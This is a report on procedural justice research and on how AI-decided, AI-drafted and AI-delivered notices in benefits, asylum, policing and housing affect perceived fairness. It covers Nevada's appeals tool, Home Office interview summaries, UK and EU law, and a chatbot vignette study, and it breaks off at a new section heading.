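# Procedural fairness when public service decisions are communicated through AI

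## What makes people see an official decision as fair

Procedural fairness is how fairly an authority reaches and communicates a decision, regardless of the result. Psychologists and legal scholars, who usually call it procedural justice, have studied it since the 1970s in courtrooms, police stops, tax audits and workplaces. They keep finding that people care about it a great deal, even when the decision goes against them. Public bodies have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to make, write or deliver decisions on benefits, housing and policing. This raises the question of whether the same decision, in the same words, seems less fair when it comes from a machine. The answer depends partly on why people care about process, which researchers disagree about.

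Suppose a council refuses a woman's claim for help with her rent because she has £17,200 in her bank account and the limit on savings is £16,000. She learns this from a decision notice, meaning the letter, message or conversation in which a public body tells a person what it has decided. She can judge both the result itself (its outcome fairness) and how the council reached it. If £5,000 of the money belongs to her mother, and she wrote this on the form but nobody seems to have read it, she may be furious about the process even if she thinks the limit is reasonable. If an officer phoned her, listened and explained the calculation, she may still think the rule is cruel but feel that the officer treated her decently.

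People's judgements of a decision's process and its outcome are partly separate. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of three decades of research, cites a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) in which ratings of process and outcome correlated at 0.64. People who like the result tend to like the process, with many exceptions. Even criminal defendants with long prison sentences were more satisfied when they thought the decision-makers were honest and unbiased.

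How much weight people give each of the two judgements also depends on the other. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, argued that researchers cannot study either one in isolation, and found across 45 studies that process typically matters more when the outcome is bad. For a public body, then, the manner of a notice matters most when it announces a refusal or sanction. But when the psychologists Skitka and Houston gave people independent evidence that a defendant was innocent, those people thought a conviction unfair however proper the trial had been. Likewise, a courteous letter will probably not help a claimant much if she knows that the council has misread her bank statement.

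### What people look for in a process

The research began with the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker, who asked students to react to simulated disputes. They sorted procedures by who has process control, which is control over the presentation of evidence and arguments, and who has decision control, which is control over the final result. People who bargain with each other keep both. In mediation, they give some process control to a third party but keep decision control. In an adversarial trial, they give up decision control but still present their own case. When an inquisitor both investigates and rules, they give up both kinds of control. Thibaut and Walker described such procedures to American students without words like "judge" or "lawyer", and a strong majority picked the adversarial one as the fairest.

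A benefits office is near the inquisitorial end. The officer gathers the facts and decides, so any control the claimant has is process control, meaning control over what she can put on the file before the decision. In *Procedure*, a study from the same research programme, LaTour, Houlden and colleagues made the link to government benefits explicit and argued that a democracy must consider how participants perceive procedures before it can identify acceptable ones.

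Officials in New Jersey in the 1980s were surprised by how much people wanted this kind of control. To clear a backlog of car accident suits worth up to $15,000, the state introduced informal, non-binding arbitration hearings. It expected the hearings to save time, but cases took longer. MacCoun recounts that the share of private settlements fell from 92% to 45%, because litigants who would otherwise have settled chose a hearing instead. They rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning or saving on costs.

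In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed a broader list of six rules for a fair procedure. Thibaut and Walker's concept of control falls under only one of them, representation. The letter lines in the table are invented examples for the refused rent claim.

| Leventhal's rule | What it requires | How it could appear in the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Similar treatment across people and over time | "The same savings limit applies to everyone who claims." |
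| Bias suppression | Safeguards against favouritism and other outside influence | "The officer who decided your claim had no earlier dealings with you." |
| Accuracy | Decisions of objectively high quality | "Your statement of 3 May shows a balance of £17,200." |
| Correctability | A way to put wrong or unfair decisions right | "If this figure is wrong, send us a newer statement and we will look again." |
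| Representation | A part in the process for the people it affects | "You told us that £5,000 belongs to your mother." |
| Ethicality | Conduct that meets general standards of fairness and morality | "We did not contact your mother without your permission." |

These rules can conflict. A magistrate who tailors each sentence to the defendant will give different sentences for the same crime, which may improve accuracy but reduces consistency. The savings limit is consistent because it treats everyone alike, but it is inaccurate for the woman whose account holds someone else's money.

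Tyler (1988), in *What Is Procedural Justice?*, used telephone interviews in Chicago to test which criteria from both lists people actually use. He analysed the answers of 652 residents who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Seven things contributed independently to their sense of fair treatment: whether the authorities were trying to be fair, their honesty, their ethical conduct, the chance to present one's case, the quality of the decision, the chance to correct errors, and the absence of bias. The mix varied with the kind of encounter but hardly at all with the kind of person. Consistency was not among the seven, although four earlier studies had found it to be the main criterion. This may be because someone with a single case has nothing to compare it with. The finding matters for automation because consistency is the strength people most readily attribute to machines,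 but someone who receives a single letter can hardly see it.

Tyler later reduced the criteria to four elements. His *Mechanisms of Legal Effect* places voice and neutrality under the fairness of decision-making, and respect and trust under the fairness of interpersonal treatment.

- **Voice** is the chance to state one's case and have it considered. In the letter: "We considered what you wrote about your mother's money, but the account is in your name alone."
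- **Neutrality** means that the authority decides by rules, openly and without prejudice. In the letter: "The limit is £16,000. You have £17,200. That is the only reason for our decision."
- **Respect** covers courtesy and also regard for the person's rights. In the letter: "You have the right to appeal, and Ms Khan on this number will help you with the form."
- **Trustworthy motives** are a sincere wish to do right by the person. In the letter: "This leaves you with your full rent to pay in June, so we have checked whether you qualify for an emergency payment."

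Voice requires being listened to as well as having a chance to speak. MacCoun mentions a case in which Los Angeles city council members visibly ignored a strip club owner's lawyer while he addressed them. They ruled against the owner, and an appeal court held that citizens have a right to courteous treatment. Trustworthy motives are probably the hardest of the four to convey in writing, because readers infer them from everything else on the page.

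### Two explanations of why process matters

Thibaut and Walker thought the reason was practical. People who cannot make the decision themselves want to influence what the decision-maker hears, because a good procedure tends to give a good result. This is the instrumental account. It fits the aims that Thibaut and Walker assigned to legal dispute resolution, which *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* (Sevier, 2019) describes as factual truth and just results. The claimant wants the council to read about her mother's money because it might change the decision.

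In the late 1980s, Tyler and the psychologist Allan Lind offered a different reason, known as the relational account. Huo, Smith and colleagues (1996) set out its steps in *Superordinate Identification, Subgroup Identification, and Justice Concerns*. People draw part of their self-worth from belonging to groups. They cannot observe their standing in a group directly, so they judge it by how the group's representatives treat them. A council officer represents the town or the state, and an officer who ignores what a claimant wrote gives her reason to think she does not count there. On this account, she minds being ignored even if the money would have made no difference.

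If that is right, treatment should matter most to people who identify with the group that the authority represents. Huo and her colleagues tested this with a postal survey of union members at a public-sector organisation, using responses from 221 people who described a conflict with a supervisor of a different ethnic background. They used standardised regression coefficients, where a larger number means a stronger link. Among people who identified strongly with the organisation, judgements of procedural fairness were linked far more strongly to the quality of treatment (0.81) than to the favourability of the outcome (0.17). The gap was smaller among weak identifiers, at 0.59 for treatment and 0.40 for outcome. Willingness to accept the supervisor's decision was also linked more strongly to treatment (0.54) than to outcome (0.26) among strong identifiers, but among weak identifiers the link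 to outcome was stronger (0.42, against 0.32 for treatment). Only 29% of the members returned the survey, and it cannot establish cause, but the pattern is hard to explain if people value fair process only as a route to better results.

Tyler and Sevier (2014), in *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?*, found that public support for courts depended more on whether people thought judges were trustworthy and cared about them than on whether they thought courts reached the truth or punished justly.

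Still, people may value good treatment partly because an official who respects a claimant is also more likely to pay her. Two studies in *The Role of Resource and Relational Concerns for Procedural Justice*, with participants in El Salvador and the United States, tested whether trust, neutrality and standing matter partly because people expect material benefits from them. The Salvadoran data supported this, but also showed that they mattered for relational reasons. The same person may also care about different things before and after a decision. MacCoun describes research by Tyler, Huo and Lind in which people still waiting for a decision preferred the procedure they thought would get them the best result, while people who already had their decision judged the procedure by how they had been treated.

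Lind and Kees van den Bos later tried to combine the two in fairness heuristic theory. People have to hand some control over their lives to authorities without knowing whether they can trust them. If they cannot tell whether the result is right, they use the process to judge. In laboratory experiments, having a voice made less difference when participants knew how others had fared. It also made less difference when they learned the outcome before the process. A benefits claimant rarely knows what her neighbours received, which should make her rely on the process. But most notices open with the result, which may reduce the effect of whatever follows. Laboratory work alone is not enough reason to redesign a letter, but testing a different order would cost little.

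### When the decision comes from a machine

"AI made the decision" can describe three different arrangements. A decision is AI-decided when the AI determines the result, as when the software in the rent case compares the balance with the limit and refuses the claim. It is AI-drafted when a person makes or approves the decision and the AI writes the text, as when a language model turns an officer's notes into a letter. It is AI-delivered when the AI conveys the decision in conversation, as when a chatbot answers the woman's question about what happened to her claim. One system can do all three.

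Studies do not always separate using AI to communicate a decision from using it to make one. In *'To whom am I speaking?'*, Bradford, Kyprianides and colleagues (2025) gave participants a fictitious online chat between a crime victim and a police operator, who was labelled as either a human or a chatbot. After the chat, the police either attended or simply recorded the crime. The chatbot seems only to communicate this outcome, but a reader could easily suppose that it had also chosen it.

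On the instrumental account, perceived fairness should change very little when a machine takes over a decision, if it is as accurate as the official and takes the claimant's evidence into account. AI drafting and delivery should have almost no effect, because a person still decides. Perceived fairness might even rise. In *Who is the fairest of them all?*, Helberger, Araujo and de Vreese (2020) surveyed 958 Dutch adults and found that most assumed AI would decide more fairly than people, with its reliance on data and calculation among the reasons given. These respondents were judging the idea of AI decisions, though, rather than a decision in their own case. Accuracy also can't be taken for granted. In *Procedural Fairness as Stepping Stone for Successful Implementation of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Hoeppner and Samek (2024) list automated systems that arbitrarily shut people out of food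 support, mistakenly cut their disability benefits or falsely accused them of fraud.

On the relational account, by contrast, a courteous, attentive letter matters because it shows that the community's representative recognises the reader as a member, so the sender has to be capable of recognising people. Bradford and colleagues argue that people may doubt this of machines, and may not regard a chatbot as a moral agent with obligations of its own and the capacity to see another's worth. If so, a claimant who believes that software wrote "we considered what you wrote about your mother's money" learns less from it about her standing, and perceived fairness should fall even though the words are the same. Bradford and colleagues point to a parallel from art, where people preferred works they believed a human had made to the same works with an AI label.

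This argument is weaker for routine letters, because few people imagine that the official behind a benefits letter was thinking of them personally. Councils sent out standard paragraphs long before language models existed, and a claimant who already reads her letter as a form loses little recognition if AI writes it. She may also take the council to be addressing her, regardless of who or what wrote the text. The relational loss should therefore depend on what the AI does. It should be largest where a person expects someone to be listening, as in a conversation, or where no human has looked at the case, and smaller for a letter that a named officer has read and signed. It should also be larger among people who identify strongly with their town or country, if the pattern in Huo's survey carries over.

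Researchers measure the human-AI fairness gap, the difference in perceived fairness between the same decision attributed to a person and to a machine. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) treats lower ratings for the machine as a possible sign of algorithm aversion, the tendency to favour human decisions over algorithmic ones even with evidence that the algorithm performs as well or better. But a lower rating is not bias when the machine really does offer less, for instance no hearing. Some researchers trace aversion to seeing a machine make a mistake, which people forgive less readily than a human one, while others have found it in people who had seen no mistake. Several studies of traffic control and university admissions found a preference for automation instead.

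A gap in fairness ratings is consistent with both accounts. Readers who rate the machine's refusal as less fair may feel unrecognised, or they may just suspect that it miscalculated. Researchers can test which by telling readers that the machine and the official are equally accurate. If the gap then closes, the instrumental account is more plausible, and if it remains, the relational one is.

Most of the evidence on such questions comes from vignette experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of a case and ask them to judge it. In a good example, Henning and Langenbach recruited 4,250 people in Germany, with quotas for age, gender and education, and had each of them read three cases: an asylum seeker who asks to move to a reception centre near his sister in Hamburg, a mother who applies for a daycare place, and a graduate who applies for a master's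 programme. Participants were randomly told that either a human or an automated system had decided, and were randomly given one of five styles of explanation, one of which was no explanation at all. This made ten groups of between 408 and 436 people. Because the groups differ only by chance and by what they read, the researchers can attribute a difference in average ratings to the text. The design is less realistic, however, because the decisions did not affect the participants themselves.

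### From fairness to legitimacy and compliance

Fair process may also help public bodies secure legitimacy and compliance. Legitimacy is the belief that an authority is entitled to decide and ought to be obeyed. Compliance means doing what a decision or rule requires. It is best measured by behaviour, and stated intention is a weaker substitute. In *Procedural Justice, Legitimacy, and the Effective Rule of Law*, Tyler (2003) acknowledges that the police can often compel obedience by force or the threat of it. But compulsion takes a lot of resources, and he defends a process-based approach, on the theory that fair process leads people to regard an authority as legitimate and that legitimacy leads them to comply voluntarily.

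This chain is a hypothesis for decisions that come from a machine. If it holds, a fairness gap would eventually lead to unpaid fines and missed appointments, but each link could fail separately. The political scientist James Gibson argued that the first link runs the other way, so that people who already accept an authority see its procedures as fair. MacCoun thinks the influence almost surely runs in both directions. MacCoun also warns that some studies use the word "compliance" when they have measured only whether people accept a decision. People who say in a survey that they accept a decision may not act on it.

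### Looking fair and being fair

Everything above concerns perceived fairness, how fair people judge a decision or process to be. They can be wrong in both directions.

MacCoun describes a settlement conference where the lawyers had agreed on terms without their clients present. The plaintiff's lawyer worried that his client would refuse because she wanted her day in court. So the judge dressed for court, took her to an otherwise empty courtroom and had her tell her story from the witness chair. After this experience of a hearing, she agreed to the settlement, even though the lawyers had set its terms before she spoke.

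Bradford and colleagues cite studies in which people saw automated traffic enforcement as less fair than enforcement by officers, even where the automated system's judgements were objectively certain or at least better. A speed camera is accurate and consistent, but it treats the driver as a suspect without the respect that might soften this, so people have some reason to rate it as less fair. Accuracy is only one part of actual fairness, and a driver with a sick child in the back seat cannot explain this to a camera.

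An authority can make a decision seem fair without making it fair. Critics of procedural justice research have worried for decades that treating people with dignity and appearing to listen is an easy way to reconcile them to bad outcomes. Language models make it even easier. MacCoun suggests comparing the signs of fair process that people receive with what actually determines the result, which doesn't require an agreed theory of justice. For example, a council can easily print "We considered what you wrote about your mother's money" in ten thousand letters, but the statement is true only if an officer or a system able to change the decision took the £5,000 into account. The council can find that out from its own files.

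## Establishing what the AI does and what the law requires of the notice

To find out whether anyone considered the £5,000, the council in the rent case has to follow the claim from the bank statement to the letter and note who or what did the work at each step. "We use AI to help with letters" is too vague. Software that tidied up an officer's sentences can't have lost what the claimant wrote about her mother, whereas software that summarised her form for the officer could have. The council needs to answer six questions:

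1. What evidence did the claimant send, and what did the council collect itself?
2. Did the officer read that evidence or an AI summary of it, and does the summary mention the £5,000?
3. Did software recommend a refusal before the officer had formed a view?
4. Who had the power to grant the claim, and what had that person read?
5. Who or what wrote the reasons, and from which material?
6. Did the claimant receive a fixed text, or did a chatbot reword it or add to it?

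It is easy to overlook what material a language model uses to write the reasons in a notice. If it turns the officer's notes into a letter, the reasons are still the officer's. But if it writes the reasons from the whole file, they may be good grounds for a refusal, while the officer may have had different ones or may not have decided yet.

### Nevada's unemployment appeals

In Nevada, AI software drafts a decision on an unemployment appeal before a referee makes the ruling. People who disagree with a ruling on their unemployment benefits can appeal to a referee at the state's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation, who hears evidence from all sides and issues a written decision within 30 days. In September 2023, the department began working with Google on software to do much of the work between the hearing and the decision. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to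 speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the software receives a transcript of the Zoom hearing, compares it with relevant cases and with state and federal law, and recommends a decision. The referee then checks the findings and the legal citations before issuing the ruling.

The software therefore does more than choose words. Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, written before the launch, described its output as a recommendation on whether the claimant should be paid. The rulings count as AI-drafted as long as the referee makes the decision, but if the referee only signs them, the AI is in effect deciding the claims.

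Nevada's AI tool for unemployment appeals costs $2.6 million, and the state had spent about $1.1 million of that by March 2026, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. Officials said the tool could produce a ruling in five minutes, while a referee working alone needs between 10 minutes and several hours. Checking the draft adds another 10 to 30 minutes, so an appeal would take 15 to 35 minutes, which is much faster for a case that now takes three hours but slower for one that takes ten minutes.

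Google's contract requires a 90% success rate, meaning state workers judge nine in ten of the tool's decisions to be correct. The department had more than 10,000 outstanding appeals in the summer of 2024, so a 90% rate would leave referees about 1,000 wrong drafts to catch. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, wants the true rate to be a bit higher. The measure also seems to assess the result more than the reasons. When the department tested the tool on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and did not gather information from all the documents. A draft with either fault can still reach the right result, but if it cites the wrong law, a claimant who appeals further would be arguing against the wrong statute. Sewell said the department had fixed both problems.

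The best protection against such errors is that the referee was at the hearing. Carl Stanfield, the department's chief information officer, made this point to Route Fifty, although he put the checking time at only three to five minutes. He also said a hearing can last up to five hours. Nobody can reread a transcript that long in half an hour, so in long cases the referee must check largely from memory and notes. The referee can see a wrong citation on the page, but has to remember a missing fact to notice its absence. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, who reviewed the contract and security documents, thought the platform itself was secure but warned that reviewers could trust the AI's decision too much.

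Claimants do not have to consent before the tool processes their appeal. State Senator Dina Neal objected that Nevada was contracting away citizens' rights without their knowledge. In *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent, the human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll writes that claimants cannot opt out and that it is unclear whether the department will tell them about the tool. Telling claimants seems more important than asking their permission. Agencies rarely need a claimant's permission for their working methods, but a claimant who doesn't know that software drafted the ruling has less reason to check whether it used all her documents.

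Driscoll's spring 2026 column describes the tool as already rolled out. By early December 2026 there appeared to be no published results from live use, such as the share of drafts that referees changed or the share of rulings that a higher body overturned. Earlier claims of success are a poor substitute for such results and should not persuade another agency to buy the same system. CDO Magazine's *Nevada Uses AI to Slash Unemployment Claims Backlog* (2025) reported 99.99% accuracy and a 30-fold increase in review speed. *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's entry for a technology award, claimed that turnaround times had fallen by up to 75%. Yet in March 2026 the department was still testing the tool on old appeals, and Sewell said that teaching it to make accurate rulings was "taking a lot longer than we thought". The award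 entry also cites timeliness benchmarks from the Department of Justice, although the Department of Labor sets them for unemployment appeals.

### Asylum interviews at the UK Home Office

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses AI earlier, before anyone has proposed a result. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group in October 2026, describes two tools. One summarises the transcripts of asylum interviews, and the other lets caseworkers search country policy information through a chat-style window. All asylum decision-makers have had the search tool since July 2025, and all caseworkers have had the summaries since April 2026. Both tools run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

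An official still decides the claim and may write every word of the refusal. But suppose an applicant says in a long interview that the police came to his brother's shop twice to ask for him, and the AI summary leaves out the second visit. The caseworker might refuse the claim because a single visit does not suggest a lasting interest in him. The caseworker's letter would be personal and well reasoned, but it would be wrong because it relied on an incomplete summary. The applicant would probably conclude that the interviewer hadn't listened.

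In the Home Office's pilot, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked information, and the evaluators removed them from the trial. Among caseworkers, 23% were not fully confident in the summaries. Open Rights Group found that spot checks in live use showed higher error rates than the pilot, and that Home Office experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July 2026. The organisation openly campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, but these findings are hard to dismiss as campaigning because they come from ministers' answers to parliamentary questions, two ministerial letters and six responses to freedom of information requests.

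They do not show how many decisions were wrong. A caseworker who distrusts a summary may check the transcript, and a tired caseworker reading a hundred pages of transcript also misses things. To find out, the Home Office would have to give the same cases to caseworkers with and without the summary and compare their decisions.

The Home Office does not tell applicants that AI has summarised their interview. A lawyer commissioned by Open Rights Group concluded in March 2026 that this could breach UK data protection law if it stops people from correcting inaccurate summaries. Sending applicants the summary before the decision would deal with much of the problem. The man with the brother would see at once that the summary left out a police visit, while a Home Office expert checking it for fluency would not.

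### Police chat and council letters

In 2025 Thames Valley Police and Hampshire and Isle of Wight Constabulary launched Bobbi, an AI chat assistant that answers the public's common non-emergency questions and passes people to a human operator when it can't help. Bobbi gives information and does not decide how the police respond to a crime, so it is a milder case than the fictitious chat that Bradford and colleagues tested. If a force used Bobbi to tell victims that an investigation had closed, that notice would be AI-delivered in the full sense.

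No English council has publicly documented using AI to draft its decisions on homelessness applications. The nearest case is a prototype from the housing ministry's digital team. MHCLG Digital's *Cutting admin, not corners* (2026) describes three months of work closely involving nine local authorities. The prototype drafted a personalised housing plan from the transcript of an assessment conversation, answered officers' questions about a case and helped them find similar ones. The plan sets out what the council and the applicant will each do to find or keep a home, and is separate from the decision on what the council owes the applicant. Officers had to review, edit and approve everything. The ministry now intends to add plan drafting to a transcription service for councils, which it hopes to make widely available in 2027.

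However, if an applicant deliberately and unreasonably refuses to take a step in their housing plan, the council can, after a warning, end some of its duties to help. An AI draft that wrongly records what the applicant agreed to could therefore seriously harm the applicant months later.

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that no council does it, because researchers may struggle to find out whether AI influenced a decision. MHCLG Digital found that councils were already experimenting with AI in homelessness services. Newham Council states on its website that AI may draft responses and help write up assessments, while officers make or review every decision that affects people's rights. Bath and North East Somerset Council says it uses AI for first versions of documents in some services. Neither statement mentions homelessness decisions. Bains, a housing solicitor, pointed out in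 2025 that without a duty to disclose, an applicant who challenges a decision may struggle to find out whether AI influenced it.

### The legal minimum

The table lists the main duties and how they stood in December 2026.

| What the public body must do | Source | If AI decides | If AI drafts | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give notice, a hearing and reasons before stopping welfare payments | *Goldberg v. Kelly* (US) | Yes | Yes | Since 1970 |
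| Give a written decision, reasons for any refusal, the right to a review and its deadline | Housing Act 1996, section 184 (England) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tell the person about the decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention | UK GDPR, as the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended it | Yes | No, if a person is meaningfully involved | Since 5 February 2026 |
| Have a legal basis for automating the decision, with safeguards | EU GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | No, unless the person relies heavily on the AI's output | Since May 2018 |
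| On request, explain how the system used the person's data | EU GDPR, Article 15 | Yes | As for Article 22 | Since May 2018 |
| Tell the person that a high-risk AI system made the decision or assisted with it | EU AI Act, Article 26 | Yes | Only if it assisted with the decision itself | Originally due August 2026; see below |
| On request, explain the AI's role in the decision | EU AI Act, Article 86 | Yes | Only if the decision rests on the AI's output | Originally due August 2026; see below |
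| Make sure people know they are talking to a machine | EU AI Act, Article 50 | If it delivers by chat | If it delivers by chat | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Offer human review and appeal, where appropriate | Federal memorandum M-25-21 (US federal agencies) | Yes | Only if its output is a principal basis for the decision | Deadline April 2026 |

*Goldberg v. Kelly* concerned New York City residents whose welfare payments the city had stopped or was about to stop. The Supreme Court held that they were entitled to a hearing before their payments stopped, and to a notice that gave the reasons. The decision-maker must be impartial, rely only on the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, and state the reasons for the decision and the evidence behind it. A language model that adds a fact from outside the hearing would therefore put the ruling at risk, even if the decision-maker had listened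 carefully.

The case protects people who already receive welfare, and in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) the Court let the government stop disability payments before a hearing. Courts now weigh the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision along with the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest. For unemployment benefits, the Social Security Act separately requires states to offer a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal to anyone whose claim they deny. Driscoll argues that Nevada's tool fares badly under *Mathews* because it might invent citations and referees might accept them without checking. This may be right, but a court would want to know how often this happens and how often referees make mistakes without the tool, and nobody has published either number.

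Under section 184, an English council that has finished its inquiries into a homelessness application must give the applicant a written decision. The decision must explain any finding against the applicant and mention the right to ask for a review, normally within 21 days. Councils miss these basic requirements even when AI is not involved, as in the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *London Borough of Newham (24 021 687)* (2026). A family had applied to Newham after another council had accepted a duty to help them. Newham told them to go back to that council and closed the case. The Ombudsman found Newham at fault because it had relied on the other council's decision without making its own, and had not sent a proper notice with review rights. Newham agreed to apologise, make a symbolic payment and invite a new application. An officer who adopts a software recommendation without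 looking at the facts seems open to much the same criticism.

### Where the extra duties for automated decisions begin

In both jurisdictions, the data protection duties specific to automated decisions depend on how much a person contributes to the decision. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It forbids them unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the affected person's explicit consent. A public body will usually need authorisation by law, and that law must contain suitable safeguards.

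A human signature may not be enough to take a decision outside Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, about a German company that calculates credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The Court did not rule on public benefits. But if an EU benefits agency used a tool like Nevada's and its staff nearly always followed the recommendation, a claimant would have a good argument that Article 22 applied. The argument would fail if the software only improved the wording of the staff's own reasons.

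Once a decision is automated, the person can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. The Court explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit too weak. The Court held that the credit company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Handing over an algorithm or a complex formula would not be enough, but the company might meet the requirement by showing how different data would have changed the result. In the rent case, that could be a single sentence: "If we had not counted the £5,000, your savings would have been £12,200, which is under the limit." The Court also held that a company cannot simply refuse because of trade secrets. It must give the disputed information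 to the regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

Claimants have a right to this explanation only if they request it, so the GDPR does not require the public body to include it in every notice. If the notice included it anyway, claimants would not have to write in for it and the public body would not have to answer those requests.

The UK has moved away from the EU's rule. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act, public bodies can automate most significant decisions as long as they provide the safeguards in the table. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information, and parallel rules cover police handling of crime data. A decision counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The Home Office's summaries very likely fall outside this definition because a caseworker makes the decision. Applicants keep their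 general data protection rights, including the right to have inaccurate data corrected, but they can hardly request corrections to a summary they don't know about.

The EU's AI Act also covers AI used before the final decision. It classes as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits or to help examine asylum applications. Authorities must tell people when such a system makes or helps make decisions about them. A person significantly affected by a decision can also ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These rules would cover a recommendation tool even if a conscientious official made the final decision. The Act exempts systems that pose no significant risk because they only perform a narrow procedural task, improve finished human work or prepare for an assessment, unless they profile people.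 Software that rewrites an officer's letter in plainer language should qualify for the exemption. An agency might argue that a tool that summarises interviews also qualifies because it only prepares for an assessment. Exempting such tools would be worrying, given the errors in the Home Office pilot.

These rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for systems of this kind to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter of the Act but depends on the same classification. A public body should therefore check the amended text to see whether either duty applies yet.

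The chatbot rule is simpler and requires providers to design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime are exempt, except those that the public can use to report a crime. In the EU, a police force therefore could not replace the operator in Bradford's experiment with a machine without disclosing the change. The rule does not cover letters. The Act also requires disclosure of some AI-written text, but only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, which excludes a private notice about someone's rent.

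The US government's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it, train the people who oversee it, and offer human review and appeal. It replaced a Biden-era memorandum that also required agencies to notify people harmed by AI-influenced decisions. Driscoll suggests that the older guidance would have protected Nevadans, but both memorandums apply to federal agencies, so neither would have bound Nevada's appeals office on its own.

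An agency that wants to say a person made a decision should be able to prove it, because so many of these duties depend on whether a person decided. The agency should keep the AI's summary, recommendation and first draft with the notice it sent, along with a record of what the official read and changed. The signed letter alone does not show whether the official spent half an hour on the case or ten seconds.

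## How much perceived fairness falls in policing, welfare and housing

A public body that knows what its AI does can look for an experiment on the same arrangement and use the result as a first estimate of how much perceived fairness will fall. Policing has one close match and a few looser ones. The best welfare studies measure trust or preference, which are related to perceived fairness but distinct from it. Nobody seems to have measured the loss of perceived fairness in housing. Researchers in these sectors have mostly studied AI that decides, advises or chats, and have largely overlooked AI-drafted decisions like Nevada's.

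### Reporting a crime to a person or a chatbot

The fictitious police chat that Bradford and colleagues tested comes closest to an AI-delivered decision. In the study, 640 people in the UK read about a woman reporting either graffiti or a burglary at her home. The operator was either a human called Robin or a chatbot called Bobbybot, and both used the same words. Participants answered nine questions about the process, such as whether the police had listened to the woman and treated her with respect, before learning whether the police would send an officer or simply record the crime. They then rated how fair this outcome was.

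Robin scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than Bobbybot on process and 0.27 higher on outcome. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, so it can be used to compare studies with different scales. A gap of 0.32 means that the average person in Robin's group rated the process as fairer than about 63% of Bobbybot's group did. The loss is noticeable, but the two groups' ratings overlap a great deal. Given the sample size, the true gap could plausibly be between about 0.15 and 0.5.

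Participants rated the process before they knew what the police would do, so they can't have been blaming Bobbybot for a disappointing result. The 0.32 drop is therefore a fairly clean measure of how much fairness people think a conversation loses when a machine conducts it. The 0.27 drop for outcome is harder to interpret, because some participants may have assumed that Bobbybot also decided whether to send anyone.

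The process gap is probably a little too large, though, because the researchers excluded people from only one group. They checked whether participants knew who Jane had been talking to. Everyone in Bobbybot's group did, but 65 of the 320 people in Robin's group thought Robin was a machine. The researchers excluded all 65, which left 575 people for the analysis. This makes sense for studying how people react when they believe they are dealing with a human. But those who mistook Robin for software may well be the ones who found the chat cold or formulaic, and people who had the same reaction to Bobbybot stayed in.

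If the 65 excluded participants rated the process the same as Bobbybot's group did on average, putting them back would reduce the gap to about 0.26. If they rated it half a standard deviation lower, the gap would be about 0.15. The gap would disappear only if they rated it about 1.25 standard deviations lower, which seems unlikely. So the exclusions cast more doubt on the size of the effect than on its existence.

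The smaller figure may be more relevant to a police force, because a force can't exclude people who mistake its human operators for software. One in five made that mistake in this study, even though the operator had a human name. Some of the loss in perceived fairness from moving to a chatbot therefore already happens when a force moves to live chat.

The paper's abstract doesn't match its results on neutrality. The abstract reports no significant difference in how neutral the two operators' decisions seemed. But participants in Robin's group were significantly more likely to agree that the police had made decisions based on the facts, with odds about 1.5 times as high, and the paper concludes that people judged the human as more neutral. The detailed results deserve more weight than the abstract, and they count against the idea that a reputation for impartiality will make up for a chatbot's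 other weaknesses.

Participants also thought that Robin explained more clearly what the police were going to do, although the explanation was the same. Bradford and colleagues suspect that a general preference for the human influenced the answers about facts, and the same could be true of the answers about clarity. If so, a police chatbot could score poorly on clarity even when its text is clear, and rewriting the text might achieve very little.

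The researchers had expected a wider gap for the more serious crime. The gap was 0.39 for the burglary and 0.25 for the graffiti, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They took this as a sign that seriousness doesn't matter, but the study was too small to rule out a real difference of that size. A police force that wants to try a chatbot would still be wise to start with minor crimes, because participants rated the whole process as less fair in the burglary case, whether a person or a chatbot ran the chat.

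Participants who thought the process was fairer also thought the outcome was fairer, and this link was about as strong for Bobbybot as for Robin. This should encourage people who write for chatbots, because it suggests that people notice whether a machine treats someone well, even though they rate it lower than a human for the same behaviour.

### Officers who follow an algorithm

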